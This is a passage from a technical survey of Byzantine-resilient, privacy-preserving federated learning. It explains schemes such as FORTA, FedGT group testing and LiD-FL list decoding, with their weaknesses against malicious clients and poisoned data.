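| Commitments by each client | 2.2 billion | 998 |

A client in ordinary federated learning would send 21.8 million numbers, so even ByzSecAgg increases a client's traffic tenfold. The short commitments also require a trusted authority to set up the system, because anyone who knew the secret parameter could forge commitments. The server still learns the distance between every pair of updates. Together, these distances determine how the updates are arranged relative to one another, but not the position or orientation of the arrangement.

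### FORTA

BREA and ByzSecAgg have to round updates to fit a finite field. *FORTA* (Shahul and Harshan, 2025) avoids this by sharing real numbers. The clients' evaluation points lie on the complex unit circle, as in DRACO's cyclic code, and Gaussian noise hides the updates. The server decodes a Fourier code, which has the familiar weakness that Byzantine clients can disguise small errors as rounding noise.

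To counter this, the server looks for the same culprits across many codewords and counts how often it flags each client. It turns the counts into weights λ that add up to 1 and changes each client's Krum score to

baseline + λ × (original score − baseline)

where the baseline is lower than every original score. Krum prefers low scores, so a client that the decoder often flags gets less of a discount. In tests with 30 clients, ten of them Byzantine, on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, this version was more accurate than ordinary Krum. All clients had similar data, and Shahul and Harshan have not yet proved convergence.

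The new score may create another weakness, because a Byzantine client can share a harmful update and still handle everyone's shares correctly. The decoder then rarely flags the client, so its λ is small, and the discount partly hides how far its update is from the others.

A more serious problem is that FORTA, as published, does not keep updates private from the server. Its clients send differences between shares, not squared distances, so the server decodes the full difference between any two updates. It also learns the sum of the accepted updates, so it can calculate each of them, however many there are. For example, if two accepted updates have a sum of 11 and a difference of 3, they must be 7 and 4. Sending squared distances, as in BREA, would prevent this, but because of the higher polynomial degree, the decoder could correct only five false answers in the 30-client test instead of ten.

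### Correct shares of a harmful update

In all three schemes, the decoder corrects false reports about shares but does not check whether the underlying update is honest. If client 2 in the BREA example shares −500 instead of 7, using the polynomial −500 + x, every share is correct and matches its commitment. The server decodes a squared distance of 504² = 254,016 and finds no error. An honest client with an update of −500 would produce the same valid codeword, so no decoder can reject it.

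Multi-Krum must therefore remove the harmful update, and it has the usual limits of outlier removal. It can miss small shifts, and So and colleagues acknowledge that a large distance may come from unusual data instead of an attack. Their convergence proof assumes that all clients' data have the same distribution. Thus, although the decoding is exact, BREA offers only the guarantee of a robust aggregation rule for the model.

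Computing distances in a finite field creates another weakness. So and colleagues assume a field large enough that distances do not wrap around, but a Byzantine client can choose values outside the honest range. In a field with 101 elements, an update that is off by 10 in one entry and by 1 in another has a squared distance of 101, which the server computes as 0. To exploit this, an attacker would need to know the honest updates quite precisely. A cryptographic proof that every entry is within the allowed range would prevent this attack.

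*Perfect Privacy for Discriminator-Based Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* (2025) uses a separate defence for each kind of cheating. One step checks that a client's normalized update is within the range expected of honest clients, verifiable secret sharing catches inconsistent shares, and a Reed–Solomon decoder corrects false computations. The added protection requires a lot of computation, as the client's work for each number it shares grows slightly faster than n³.

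Clients can also compute correctly from false data. If someone labels pictures of a 9 as 8, the client's gradient is the true gradient on those pictures, and its shares are correct too. The same problem arises in codes where the server assigns the data. If that data contains false labels, all 2s + 1 workers compute the same harmful gradient and the vote is unanimous. A cryptographic proof of correct training would show only that the gradient was computed correctly from the data. To detect poisoned data, a defence has to examine the data or test how the updates affect the model.

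### Finding malicious clients by group testing

*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) uses group testing to look for malicious clients without inspecting individual updates. Laboratories use this method to find a few infected people by testing mixed samples. The server puts the clients into overlapping groups and learns only the sum of each group's updates. It tests the effect of each sum and infers from the results which clients are probably malicious.

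In their smallest example, group 1 contains clients 1, 2 and 4, and group 2 contains clients 2, 3 and 5. If only group 1 fails its test, group 2's result clears client 2, leaving clients 1 and 4 as suspects. If both groups fail, client 2 may be the only malicious client, or each group may contain a different one. The table of group members acts like the parity checks of a code, and the pattern of failed tests acts like a syndrome. Because tests can be wrong, the decoder computes how likely each client is to be malicious.

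The method works only if some groups have no malicious clients. In the example, one randomly placed malicious client has a 20% chance of making both groups fail, and two have an 80% chance. Larger designs have the same problem when there are more malicious clients.

Xhemrishi and colleagues guarantee a level of privacy, but they don't guarantee that the decoder will find every malicious client. The server can add and subtract the group sums, so the level of privacy depends on the smallest number of clients that remain in any such combination. Here that number is three, so the clients have the same privacy as in secure aggregation among three clients. The guarantee covers only the group sums. Suppose the server removes client 2 and also collects the sum of the other four updates in the same round. If it adds the two group sums and subtracts this new sum, it gets twice client 2's update. An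 honest client could lose its privacy this way if the decoder wrongly identifies it as malicious.

The server needs its own small data set to test the groups. It measures how well each group's combined model performs, sorts the groups into clusters, and treats the best cluster as clean. At least one group therefore always passes, even if every group contains a malicious client.

In the main experiment, some of 15 clients changed labels in their CIFAR-10 data to make the model confuse particular classes. FedGT made this attack much less successful. It also did much better than a geometric median computed under secure aggregation, and used less communication. FedGT suits groups of up to about 50 organizations better than millions of phones. It is one of the few methods here that directly targets poisoned data.

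### Keeping several models when most clients are hostile

An attacker who registers enough fake clients can outnumber the honest ones. A majority vote or a median then fails, but coding theory has a weaker goal for such cases. In list decoding, the decoder may return a short list of candidates, as long as the correct one is among them. Liu, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *LiD-FL*, apply this to federated learning. Their server keeps a list of q models and repeats five steps:

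1. It picks one model and one client at random and sends the model to the client.
2. The client trains the model on its own data and returns an update.
3. The server applies the update and adds the result to the list as a new candidate.
4. All clients receive the q + 1 models. Each honest client votes for the one with the lowest loss on its own data.
5. The server deletes the model with the fewest votes.

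Let γ be the share of honest clients. The list must have at least 1/γ models, rounded down, so one model is enough when most clients are honest. With 30% honest clients, the minimum is three models, plus a fourth during the vote. If all the honest clients choose the same model, it gets at least 30% of the votes. The model with the fewest votes of the four gets at most 25%, so the server never deletes the honest clients' choice.

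Liu and colleagues prove that the best model on the list approaches the optimum for strongly convex losses when all clients have similar data. A round is certain to help only if the server picks both the best model and an honest client, which happens with probability γ/q. This probability is 10% when 30% of clients are honest and 60% when 60% are. The remaining error is proportional to q/γ, so it is six times as large in the first case.

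The proof also assumes that clients judge the models reliably. With 30% honest clients and three models, each loss estimate must be accurate more than 95.5% of the time. The guarantee can fail with probability up to δ in each round, so 99% certainty over 1,000 rounds requires a δ of 0.00001, and a smaller δ requires more clients.

In image classification tests, including some with neural networks, LiD-FL withstood several attacks by a hostile majority. Methods such as Bant can do this too, but they need trusted data on the server, and Liu and colleagues point out that there may be none when privacy matters. LiD-FL doesn't need trusted data, though the server sees the selected client's update. LiD-FL is also slow because it sends every model to every client for a single client's training. In a preliminary test, it performed better when robust rules combined several clients' updates into new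 candidates. The server can't identify which model in the final list is good, so each client tests the models on its own data and chooses one.
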